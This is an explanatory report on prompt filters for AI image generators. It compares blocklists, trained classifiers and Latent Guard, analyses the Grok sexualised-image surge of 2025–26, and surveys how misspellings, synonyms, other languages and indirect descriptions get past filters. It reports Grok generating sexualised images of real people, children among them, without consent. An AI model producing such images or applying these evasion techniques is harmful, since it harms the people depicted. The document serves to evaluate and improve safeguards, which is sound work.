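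Artists have also complained. In a 2025 Adobe forum thread, *More specific feedback needed when generative AI prompts violate user guidelines*, one user argued that the company's rules would forbid Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, Michelangelo's *David* and anti-war art that shows violence. These complaints show which groups are affected, but they don't measure how often it happens.

An appeal can correct some mistakes and give the service examples for improving its rules. OctoML, which generated pictures for Civitai, added a filter that blocked the prompt "woman nude" when 404 Media tested it for *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The refusal named OctoML and included the question "Is this a mistake?" and a link. This at least lets users know they can object, though it doesn't help those who give up.

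### Blocklists compared with trained classifiers

Although a classifier can consider the whole prompt, it may not make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a blocklist. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that long blocklists stop more harm than classifiers but also suppress more harmless text. That work, *Performance and Risk Trade-offs for Multi-word Text Prediction at Scale* (Vashishtha, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), supports the claim, but it concerns software that suggests the next words as someone types.

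Vashishtha and colleagues tested a blocklist and four classifiers on sentences about different groups of people. The table shows what percentage of the suggestions that got past each filter were harmful.

| Subject | No filter | Blocklist | Four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 31% | 8% | 21–25% |
| Nationality or region | 46% | 2% | 29–43% |
| Race | 17% | 0% | 6–9% |
| Religion | 39% | 9% | 29–41% |
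| Sexual orientation | 47% | 22% | 31–45% |

The blocklist did best on every subject, but it also halved the typing that the software saved. HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, reduced the saving by about a sixth, and Google and Jigsaw's Perspective reduced it by only 3%. Even on Amazon product reviews, which contain little abuse, the blocklist reduced the saving by 35%.

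The blocklist was also unfair to some groups because it contained the names of only some countries. It removed suggestions about Ukraine and the Central African Republic but kept those about China and the United States. An image service with a similar list could refuse to illustrate a news story about one war but accept a request for the same scene from another.

For image prompts, Liu and colleagues compared a blocklist with a language model and with Latent Guard, their own filter. Latent Guard checks whether a prompt's embedding lies close to that of a forbidden concept, so it can flag a prompt that doesn't contain the exact word. The first test used artificial prompts, and the harmful ones named a concept on the list. Half of the prompts were harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The blocklist scored 80.5%, the language model 74.7% and Latent Guard 86.8%.

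On two collections that include real users' prompts, the order changed.

| Filter | Accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion | Accuracy on I2P++ |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| Language model | 75.2% | 65.0% |
| Latent Guard | 79.4% | 70.1% |

The researchers also generated a picture from every prompt, replaced the pictures from flagged prompts with blank ones, and used two image classifiers to check for inappropriate content. For Unsafe Diffusion, 31.5% of the pictures had such content after the blocklist, 13.8% after the language model and 2.9% after Latent Guard. A filter that blocked every prompt would score 0%, so these figures measure only how much inappropriate content gets through.

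The blocklist therefore let through the least harm in the typing study and the most in the image study, probably because its words matched the typing study's test sentences better. Vashishtha and colleagues built those sentences from templates that named nationalities, religions and other groups, and many of those names were on the list. Real users' image prompts can describe a harmful picture without any listed word. A blocklist has high recall only if people use the words on it, so changed wording is a serious problem.

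We can't tell from these comparisons how well a good current classifier would do. The four classifiers in the typing study date from 2021 or earlier, and the language model in the image study was small (7 billion parameters). The image study also reports accuracy, which combines missed requests and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests each filter would refuse on a live service.

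Simple checks are still faster. The language model took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about a thousandth of a second to an image model that already computes the embedding. A service can save time by sending a language model only the prompts that a fast rule flags as suspicious, but the language model then can't catch anything the rule misses.

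## Grok from December 2025: a test on real requests

A blocklist works only if people type the words on it, and in the winter of 2025–26 many users of X did. They asked Grok, X's chatbot, mostly in plain language, to undress or sexualise people in photographs that others had posted. Grok replied in public, so outside researchers could collect requests and pictures that would have been hidden from them on a private service. The episode is therefore the best public evidence on whether screening by word statistics could stop live abuse, although nobody outside the company knows exactly which checks were running at any given time.

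### The surge

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation under Canadian privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), people can call on the @Grok account for a public reply on X, chat with Grok privately inside X, or use a separate website or app.

xAI let users ask the @Grok account for pictures in March 2025, and for edits to existing pictures about a month later. In July it introduced a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to the separate website, where they could alter the picture and then post the result on X.

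On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million pictures from the @Grok account between that day and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They published their analysis in the New York Times alongside an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit.

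| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures analysed | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | 20,000 chosen at random, posted 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised pictures of women | Sexualised pictures of men, women or children |
| Share of pictures | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Some of the gap comes from the two definitions. CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures met this definition, and CCDH extrapolated from that sample to all 4.6 million pictures.

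CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised pictures of children. The estimate is based on 101 such pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging ages could widen that range.

Neither organisation could tell whether the people shown had agreed to the pictures. But by both estimates, around half of Grok's output was sexualised, and when abuse is that common, even a fairly crude rule stops many more harmful requests than harmless ones.

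### What people typed

The best sample of the requests comes from the European non-profit AI Forensics. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by content. A language model classed at least a quarter of them as requests for a picture. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 as image requests, which doesn't match Bouchaud's account.

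Bouchaud made a word cloud of the image requests, in which more frequent words appear larger. The largest words included "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". "Bikini" and "clothing" give some indication of a request's subject, but "her" and "put" appear in many kinds of harmless edits and would be useful for screening only in combination with other words. The word cloud doesn't include counts, so we can't tell how many of the abusive requests contained at least one of these words.

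Bouchaud separately collected 20,000 of Grok's pictures from the same week, and only 6% of them showed a public figure that the labelling model recognised. Most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. A rule that paired celebrities' names with words for undress would therefore have missed most of these requests.

Checking whose photograph it was would have been more useful. About 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the user had not written the original post. These figures include people asking Grok to check a fact, so they don't measure abuse. X can see who posted a photograph, so it could apply a rule about clothing only when a user wants to alter someone else's photograph. People could then still edit pictures of themselves, though anyone could avoid the rule by saving a photograph and uploading it again.

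About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 pictures. One of Google's Gemini models classified 53% of the pictures as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 pictures gave similar results. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through these by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire.

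Grok also produced Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda, sometimes in response to prompts that named them. Bouchaud took this as a sign that xAI was not filtering prompts well enough. A blocklist could have caught the prompts that used these names, but it could also have blocked some from people illustrating a history lesson.

### The case for blocking key phrases

*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), makes a stronger case for keyword rules. CIR examined 1,625 requests for abusive pictures from a single hour on 7 January 2026. More than half contained repeated or very similar wording, including dozens of near-identical prompts that people seemed to have copied and pasted. CIR concluded that X could quickly curb the abuse by blocking key phrases, without unduly affecting people who wanted other kinds of picture.

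Requests about women made up 72% of the sample, and 98% of them were sexualised, compared with 66% of requests about men. Many requests about men were instead meant to humiliate them, for example by making them look fat or childish or turning them into a racial caricature. A list of words for nudity would therefore miss many of the abusive requests about men.

The repetition suggests that blocking a short list of phrases could have stopped many requests, but we can't tell how many from CIR's data. X limits access to its data, so CIR had to find requests by searching for keywords. A rule that blocked those keywords would have caught every request in the sample, because CIR collected only requests that contained them. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate a rule's recall or the share of all requests that were abusive.

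CIR also did not test its phrases on harmless requests, such as a shop asking to show its swimwear on a model or someone asking to change the clothes in their own holiday photograph. AI Forensics' unfiltered posts would be much better for this test. Researchers could search the image requests from the week before for the phrases repeated in CIR's hour, and have reviewers judge every request, whether or not it contained a phrase. That would give both recall and a false positive rate.

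CIR pointed out that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana "far less visibly", and took this as evidence that basic safeguards work. The evidence is reasonable but weak, because those services normally show pictures only to the person who asked for them. The comparison also can't separate the effect of prompt filtering from the effects of other safeguards.

Account limits might have worked as well as phrase rules. CIR found that prolific users were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse and recommended closer checks on them. Fontana and colleagues saw the same pattern later in the winter. Of the 839 users in their data who obtained sexualised pictures of real people, the 170 who did so more than once accounted for 56.2% of the cases. If X had stopped each user after one confirmed case, it could have prevented many of these cases without predicting anyone's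 wording, though it would still have missed everyone's first attempt.

### Plain words or disguised ones?

xAI already had some word checks before the surge. It told the Privacy Commissioner that it filtered both prompts and pictures, partly with classifiers that looked for specific keywords such as "child". A check like that does nothing about a request to change an adult's clothes.

X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who had avoided the safeguards by using innocent-looking terms. AI Forensics said users did not need to circumvent anything because simple prompts worked. But Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents that found people using substitute terms, so the companies' explanation is true of some requests.

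CIR's sample can't show how common plain wording was, because a search for known words mostly finds people who use them. AI Forensics collected its posts without such a search, and plain terms still dominated the word cloud. This suggests that plain wording was common in late December and that a simple rule could have stopped many requests then. It doesn't show how many people would have switched to other words once the rule was in place.

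### Why the share of revealing pictures fell

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on 8 January it stopped the @Grok account from responding to prompts that would produce sexualised pictures of identifiable people. On the same day, xAI and X limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics and CIR date this paywall to 9 January.

AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's pictures showing people in minimal attire had dropped from 53% to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop is consistent with a prompt filter working quickly, but the filter and the paywall began at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which one caused it.

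The paywall could in principle explain the whole drop in pictures showing minimal attire. AI Forensics reports that verified users generated 22% of the pictures before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' pictures showed minimal attire before the paywall, compared with 65% of everyone else's, the overall share would have been 53%. It would then have fallen to 10% once only verified users could make pictures, even without a new filter. The real gap between the two groups may have been much smaller, but AI Forensics did not publish separate figures for them. Comparing verified users' pictures before and after the paywall would be a much better test of the filter.

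Other things changed in those two weeks. On 3 January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X suspended some accounts, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Paying subscribers may have been more careful because, as CIR notes, their billing details usually make them easier to trace. Some people may have lost interest.

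X has not published how its filter works. On 14 January, X said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). These could include checks on the prompt, the uploaded photograph or the finished picture.

Grok's later behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Either a list of forbidden garments or an image classifier that reacted only to more revealing clothes would have this effect.

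In March, X told the Privacy Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. AI Forensics measured a larger improvement, but it may have counted different things. The Commissioner noted that it was unclear what total X had halved, so we can't tell from the claim how much abuse remained.

### Other routes to the same pictures

AI Forensics measured the drop only on the public @Grok account. In the same policy brief, it says it examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also warns that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X.

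xAI says that it extended its restrictions to the website and app on 14 January. On 22 January, however, Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions did not apply there. Part of the difficulty is that xAI allows some nudity of imaginary adults, so a filter on those services has to distinguish a real person from an invented one. The words of the prompt may give no clue.

On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users were already using to make sexual images of children. Both still worked when CIR published its analysis. CIR argued that X could find such methods just as quickly and update its rules, but this takes staff. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a news report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

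### After the restrictions

After X announced its restrictions in January, nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised pictures, but the chatbot still made some even when the reporters said that the people shown did not consent. That warning was in the prompt, so Grok could have refused without analysing the photograph.

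Fontana and colleagues collected their data later, from 19 February to 27 March. Grok still made a sexualised picture of a real person in about 3% of the public conversations in which it made a picture. Cases appeared throughout the period, and the share peaked at just over 6% on one day.

The 53% and 3% figures are based on different counts, so they don't show a fall. AI Forensics counted any picture of someone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased.

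Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases specifically involved swimwear, although "bikini" had been one of the most prominent words in December. Much larger shares involved a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or a change of pose or viewing angle (20.2%). A filter aimed at bikinis would produce this pattern, because refused requests produced no picture and so never entered the data. But users' tastes may also have changed, and the December word cloud, unlike the confirmed cases, included requests that Grok had refused or ignored.

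For the same reason, more than 3% of the requests people typed may have been abusive. Even so, abuse was probably a much smaller part of the traffic than in early January, so a word rule that was right nearly every time during the surge would now be wrong in a larger share of the requests it flagged.

### The position in late 2026

Partial evidence from the summer points to some improvement. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes an investigation in which WIRED reporters went through hundreds of public links to Grok's website. They found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos made without the subjects' consent, and said that users often got past the filters with indirect descriptions. But researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of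 deepfake forums had also complained about tighter moderation. Neither observation measures how much the abuse had declined.

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing. It was also testing a system that would take more account of a prompt's context. The Commissioner concluded in June that the companies had still not demonstrated that their safeguards worked, and had recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they did. X and xAI rejected the suspension but agreed to annual independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics. If those reports include false alarms as well as missed requests, they could provide some of the evidence that has been lacking.

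The dispute over plain and disguised wording has reached the US courts. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's businesses on 23 November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing Grok. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the company's reply that people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

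Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. In October, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and the case remains open (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission had not announced a decision in its own investigation by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

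In January, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. If these include the requests that Grok refused and record which check stopped each one, investigators could compare random samples of paying users' requests from before and after 8 January. They could then separate the effect of the prompt filter from that of the paywall.

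## How changed wording defeats keyword filters

A blocklist matches the characters in a prompt, so anyone can get past it by changing the characters while keeping the meaning, which is what the image model responds to. Many Grok users didn't need to do this in December 2025, when plain words still worked, but a refusal gives people a reason to try.

Suppose a children's hospital runs an image service for its patients and blocks the word "clown" because clowns frighten some of them. A child who wants a picture of one can misspell the word, use another name for a clown, ask in Spanish, or describe a man with a red nose, white face paint and enormous shoes. Each method breaks a different assumption behind the rule and needs a different defence.

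### Altered spelling

A simple word match finds a word only when it is written with the same characters as the keyword. It misses words that contain typing errors, look-alike letters from other alphabets, punctuation, or invisible characters.

The usual defence is text normalisation, or cleaning up a copy of the prompt before checking it. A program converts capitals to lower case, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, deletes invisible characters and corrects likely spelling mistakes. If the service also sends the cleaned copy to the image model, the filter and the model work from the same text, but the cleaning can then spoil an unusual name or lettering that the user wants in the picture.

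Thorough cleaning also creates false alarms. If the hospital's program deletes spaces and punctuation to find words that users have split up, "soft music, low notes" becomes "softmusiclownotes", which contains "clown". When only the cleaned copy matches, the service can run a second check instead of refusing the request outright.

Trained filters cope fairly well with accidental errors. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) added random typing errors to harmful prompts and measured how much recall three filters lost. Depending on how heavily they altered the text, OpenAI's moderation tool lost 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points, and an openly available text classifier lost 0.7 to 6.6. But random errors fall mostly on harmless words, while someone trying to avoid a filter alters the harmful ones. Class-RAG's much larger losses when punctuation broke up words are a better guide to the effect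 of deliberate changes.

Normalisation can't help with made-up strings, because they have no correct spelling to restore. Such a string can look like nonsense to a reader and still have almost the same embedding as a forbidden word, so the image model treats the two alike. The service has to check the embedding instead. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a filter, GuardT2I, that uses a language model to turn the embedding back into ordinary language, which a program can then check.

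### Synonyms and Latent Guard

A blocklist also depends on people using the names on the list. Adding synonyms helps, but the list grows quickly and catches more harmless prompts. Latent Guard, a filter Liu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the list of forbidden concepts but looks for them in the text encoder's embeddings rather than in the prompt's spelling.

To train it, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the harm. For example, "a man gets killed" became "a man gets kissed". They left the text encoder, CLIP, unchanged and trained a small layer on top of it. Training moved each harmful prompt's embedding towards that of its concept and away from those of the harmless prompts. The layer compares the prompt with one concept at a time and gives more weight to words related to that concept, so "killed" counts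 for more than "man" when the concept is murder.

The service computes the embedding of every listed concept once and stores it. When a prompt arrives, the filter measures the cosine distance between the prompt's embedding and each stored one, and blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold. A moderator can add a concept to the list without retraining anything.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on three sets of harmful prompts. The explicit set named the forbidden concept. For the synonym set, a language model replaced that name with another word. For the adversarial set, a program replaced it with a string chosen to keep the prompt's embedding nearly the same. Each set also contained an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers repeated the tests with 145 concepts they had left out of training, and gave both filters a list of the concepts in each test.

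| Filter | Explicit wording | Synonyms | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, 578 training concepts | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Latent Guard, 578 training concepts | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Word list, 145 new concepts | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Latent Guard, 145 new concepts | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list beat Latent Guard when the prompts named new concepts explicitly, but it did no better than guessing once the wording changed. The harmless prompts were the same in all three sets, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from harmful prompts that the list missed. Because harmful prompts make up half of each set, recall falls by twice as much as accuracy. For the new concepts, Latent Guard's recall fell by about 9 percentage points between the explicit and synonym sets, while the word list's fell by about 83 points, so the list caught at most 17% of the harmful prompts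 with synonyms.

Simply comparing CLIP's own embeddings doesn't achieve this. That method scored 55.7% on synonyms for the training concepts, about the same as the word list. When Latent Guard was trained without the harmless rewrites, the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt from the synonym set as more suspicious than a random harmless one fell from 91% to 61%.

Matching by meaning extends each listed concept to similar wording, but it doesn't cover a kind of harm that nobody has listed. When Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts from the list, accuracy on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

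Latent Guard did much worse on a newer set of harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues found that it caught 37% of them and wrongly flagged 3.8% of prompts based on ordinary photo captions. Some of the harmful prompts asked for company logos or cartoon characters, which a list of violent and sexual concepts would not cover, so some of the misses may come from a difference in what counts as harmful. If 0.5% of a service's requests were harmful and the filter performed at these rates, only about one in 21 flagged requests would be harmful.

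### A word list that beat a classifier

The newer prompts come from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a word list against more recent filters. They collected 6,432 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, ran them through an early version of Stable Diffusion, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two pictures was harmful. The table shows how many prompts succeeded with each filter in place.

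| Filter | Successful prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Better of two image classifiers | 51.0% |
| All four combined | 8.9% |

The word list did better than the classifier, largely because it blocked more prompts for copyrighted material. Only 2.3% of the prompts for logos succeeded against the word list, compared with 62.7% against the classifier, which was not designed to detect logos. Both filters stopped nearly all the sexually explicit prompts.

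These results overstate how well a word list would work in practice. Existing lists did not cover the prompts well enough, so Zhang and colleagues built their own to match the 14 categories. A service writing its list before the abuse begins could not tailor it this way. The results also don't measure false alarms, because all the test prompts were harmful, and a list long enough to cover 14 kinds of harm could cause many.

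The researchers then changed the wording of the requests. Made-up strings got many harmful requests past the word list, but the text classifier caught most of them because the strings still carried a harmful meaning. Indirect descriptions written by a language model, by contrast, often got past the classifier. A service therefore catches more by running both kinds of filter, although some reworded prompts still got past all four filters together.

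### Other languages and dialects

An English word list can miss prompts written in other languages. A service can reduce this problem by translating each prompt before checking it, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis from Delft (Pladet, 2024), compared DALL·E 3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts in English and Dutch. DALL·E blocked 95% of the sexual prompts in English and 94% in Dutch, while Stable Diffusion blocked 58% in English and 11% in Dutch.

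Stable Diffusion's standard filter checks the finished picture, so a Dutch prompt could also pass because the model processed the Dutch incorrectly and generated something harmless. This may explain part of the gap in its blocking rates between languages. Pladet concluded that a lower blocking rate in one language doesn't necessarily mean more harmful pictures.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that two diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures from harmful Chinese prompts, but only because they couldn't interpret the prompts and produced damaged or unrelated images. Newer generators that combine a language model with an image model could interpret the prompts and were more likely to produce unsafe pictures. Services that use these newer generators therefore need filters that cover every language the generator can interpret.

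Newer audits suggest that differences in detection between major languages have become small, at least for one widely used filter. When Kim and colleagues translated their harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% of them in English, 31.9% in standard German and 27.7% in standard Arabic. It did worse on regional varieties, catching 24.1% in Bavarian and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. A language model wrote all these versions, and no native speakers checked them.

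Dialects can also cause false alarms. The open text classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English, a variety spoken mainly by Mexican Americans. These speakers aren't trying to avoid a filter, yet they would have to change the way they write to get an ordinary picture. A classifier trained only on standard English had an average gap in false alarms of 11.5 percentage points between standard English and the dialects, but the gap fell to about 0.1 points when dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data. But the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the problem may be harder to fix with real users.

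Many people also mix languages within a sentence. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, who wrote prompts in whatever language they liked. The researchers ran two text filters on the mixed-language prompts, then translated the prompts into English and ran the filters again.

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
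|---|---|---|
| Flagged only after translation | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only in the original | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged both times | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the first row, which shows that mixing languages let some prompts past the filters. But nearly as many verdicts changed the other way. In one example, a filter flagged a request for a man holding a rope when the word for rope was in another language, but passed it in English. Translation changed which prompts the filters flagged much more than it changed the total. A service could check both versions and act if either is flagged. This would have raised the share flagged by ShieldGemma from 4.9% to 7.0%, though we can't tell how many of the extra flags would have been correct.

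### Harmful scenes described through harmless parts

Even a perfect list of words in every language misses requests that describe something without naming it. A child who wants a picture of a clown can ask for a red nose, face paint and enormous shoes, none of which would be on a sensible list. Banning "nose" would be absurd, and banning the combination would catch only this one description.

A service can defend against changed wording by judging the prompt as a whole. It can use a language model to describe the picture the prompt would probably produce, then check that description against its policy. This takes more computation than matching words, and it works only if the model can interpret the combined details correctly.

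That knowledge can be lacking when the harm depends on a particular culture. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a prompt filter let through 98.9% of culture-specific prompts, compared with 92.1% of the comparison prompts. Adding a filter on the finished picture helped little, as between 94.4% and 97.8% of the culture-specific prompts got past both filters across five image models. The filters were weak overall, but the comparison prompts more often contained an obvious cue that at least one of them could detect.

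In tests published in 2026, Rastogi and colleagues encouraged participants to write innocent-looking prompts for leading companies' models, including Google's Imagen. The participants submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures that they considered harmful. Not all of these would break a company's rules. One picture, for example, showed people in India keeping peacocks as pets, which is illegal there. The total is therefore not a count of filter failures, but it shows how much harm local people can recognise in prompts with no suspicious words.

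Some newer systems add a later check because the prompt may not contain enough evidence. *InGuard* scores the prompt's embedding, alters the embeddings of risky prompts and then inspects an early estimate of the picture. It reports a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five openly available image models. That figure covers all three steps, so we can't tell how many harmful requests the prompt check would catch by itself.

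### What evasion does to word counts

Evasion also distorts the statistics that a service uses to write its rules. Suppose the hospital's service gets 1,000 requests a week containing "clown", 900 for clowns and 100 for clownfish. The hospital blocks the word. A month later, 90 requests a week still ask for clowns by name, 400 ask in other words and get a picture, and the other 410 are no longer sent.

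The rule reduces clown images by 56%, and the service still produces 400 a week. If the request log stores only completed requests, though, the rule seems to have stopped them all, because "clown" no longer appears in the log.

A log that includes refusals can also make a rule seem less useful than it is. The rule now flags 190 requests a week, 100 of them for clownfish, so its precision has fallen from 90% to 47%. A manager might remove the rule for that reason, and the old requests could then return.

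The new wording is also hard to find by counting. If the 400 reworded requests are spread evenly across 80 expressions, each expression appears only five times a week, and Church and Hanks' minimum count would exclude them all. Until reviewers label some of these requests as harmful, they are also counted as harmless. A term that only evaders use would then appear only in the harmless group, so its log-odds score would be negative, as if it indicated a harmless request.

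Counts lag behind new wording because a new expression stands out only after it has become common and reviewers have labeled examples. Users can find a way past a filter much faster, as they did on Grok. To judge whether a rule has worked, a service needs a measure that doesn't depend on the blocked words, such as the share of harmful pictures in a random sample that reviewers check every week.

### Rewording after a refusal

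A service can find new wording sooner by looking at what people type just after a refusal. It has to store refused prompts and link each one to the same account's next few requests. A program can then pick out requests that have a similar embedding but no longer contain the blocked word, and list the words the user added.

Rewording alone is weak evidence of evasion, since the typical user changes several terms between prompts. It is more useful to compare the words users add after a refusal with the words they add at other times. If "payaso", Spanish for clown, appears in 40 of 1,000 requests that follow a refusal but in only 1 of 10,000 other requests, it is 400 times as common after a refusal. A reviewer could notice this even though the word is rare in the log overall.

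Pladet's thesis gives some idea of what such monitoring would find. Stable Diffusion had blocked 288 of the 500 sexual prompts in English. Pladet added harmless details to these and tried them again, and 72 produced a picture. About 93% of these pictures were safe, leaving five unsafe ones. In Dutch, 36 of the 57 blocked prompts produced a picture on the second try, and four of these pictures were unsafe. Most of the prompts that got through the second time therefore produced pictures without the harmful content. Real users may be more persistent, and they can look at each result before trying again.

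A reworded request should lead to a review rather than a penalty, because services refuse many harmless requests and the people who made them, such as children who wanted a clownfish, will also try again. When reviewers confirm that a reworded request is harmful, they can add it to a library like Class-RAG's without waiting for the new word to become common. This monitoring requires the service to record what each account asked for, and it fails when someone opens a new account.

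### Models with no filter to evade

Nothing described so far works when people run an image model on their own computers. They can remove its filters, and no company receives a log of their requests, so no company can count the words in them, search past requests or follow up on refusals.

Such models are easy to find. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that after Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models.

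Hugging Face also lets people run models through web apps called Spaces. Spaces are hosted, so filters and logs are possible, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of checks on the finished picture in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. Seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman in an AI-generated test picture when researchers asked in plain words. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

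AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and recorded the requests people made. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. With abuse that common, even a simple word filter could prevent a lot of harm on these Spaces, at least until users changed their wording.

For models that people download, the sharing site is the last place where anyone can intervene. It can search model names and descriptions for telltale words, but uploaders can change those words as easily as users can change a prompt. Testing what a model does is harder to evade. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce sexual images of people without their consent, and found some that could. A sharing site could run a similar test on each image model before offering it for download.

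## Harm that shows only in the image

Someone who rewords a request to get past a filter still has to convey what they want in the prompt. But even a perfect reading of the prompt would miss harm that the user never asked for, or that depends on whose photograph they upload or what they do with the resulting image.

### Harm that the model adds

Image models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and they reproduce the associations in them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (*Safe Latent Diffusion*, 2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. An image classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures overall, but in more than 75% of those for Japan. The training data had a similar bias. Of the 100 training pictures that best matched "japanese body", 90% showed explicit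 nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

This could mislead a service that uses an image classifier to decide which requests count as harmful. "Japanese" would get a high log-odds score, although the word is harmless and the nudity came from the model. A rule that blocks the word would also block requests for Japanese gardens.

Schramowski and colleagues also created I2P, the collection of prompts that later researchers used to test Class-RAG and Latent Guard. They searched Lexica for 26 terms related to harms such as violence and self-harm, and took the prompts behind up to 250 pictures for each term. This gave 4,703 different prompts. The text classifier Perspective rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. But when the researchers generated ten unfiltered pictures from each prompt, their image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. The share of a prompt's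 pictures that were flagged was only weakly related to its toxicity score and had no apparent link to frequent words.

The 39% figure doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose these prompts based on pictures the prompts had already produced. The researchers also estimate that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable pictures. If the classifiers caught every inappropriate picture, the true share of inappropriate pictures would be about 33%.

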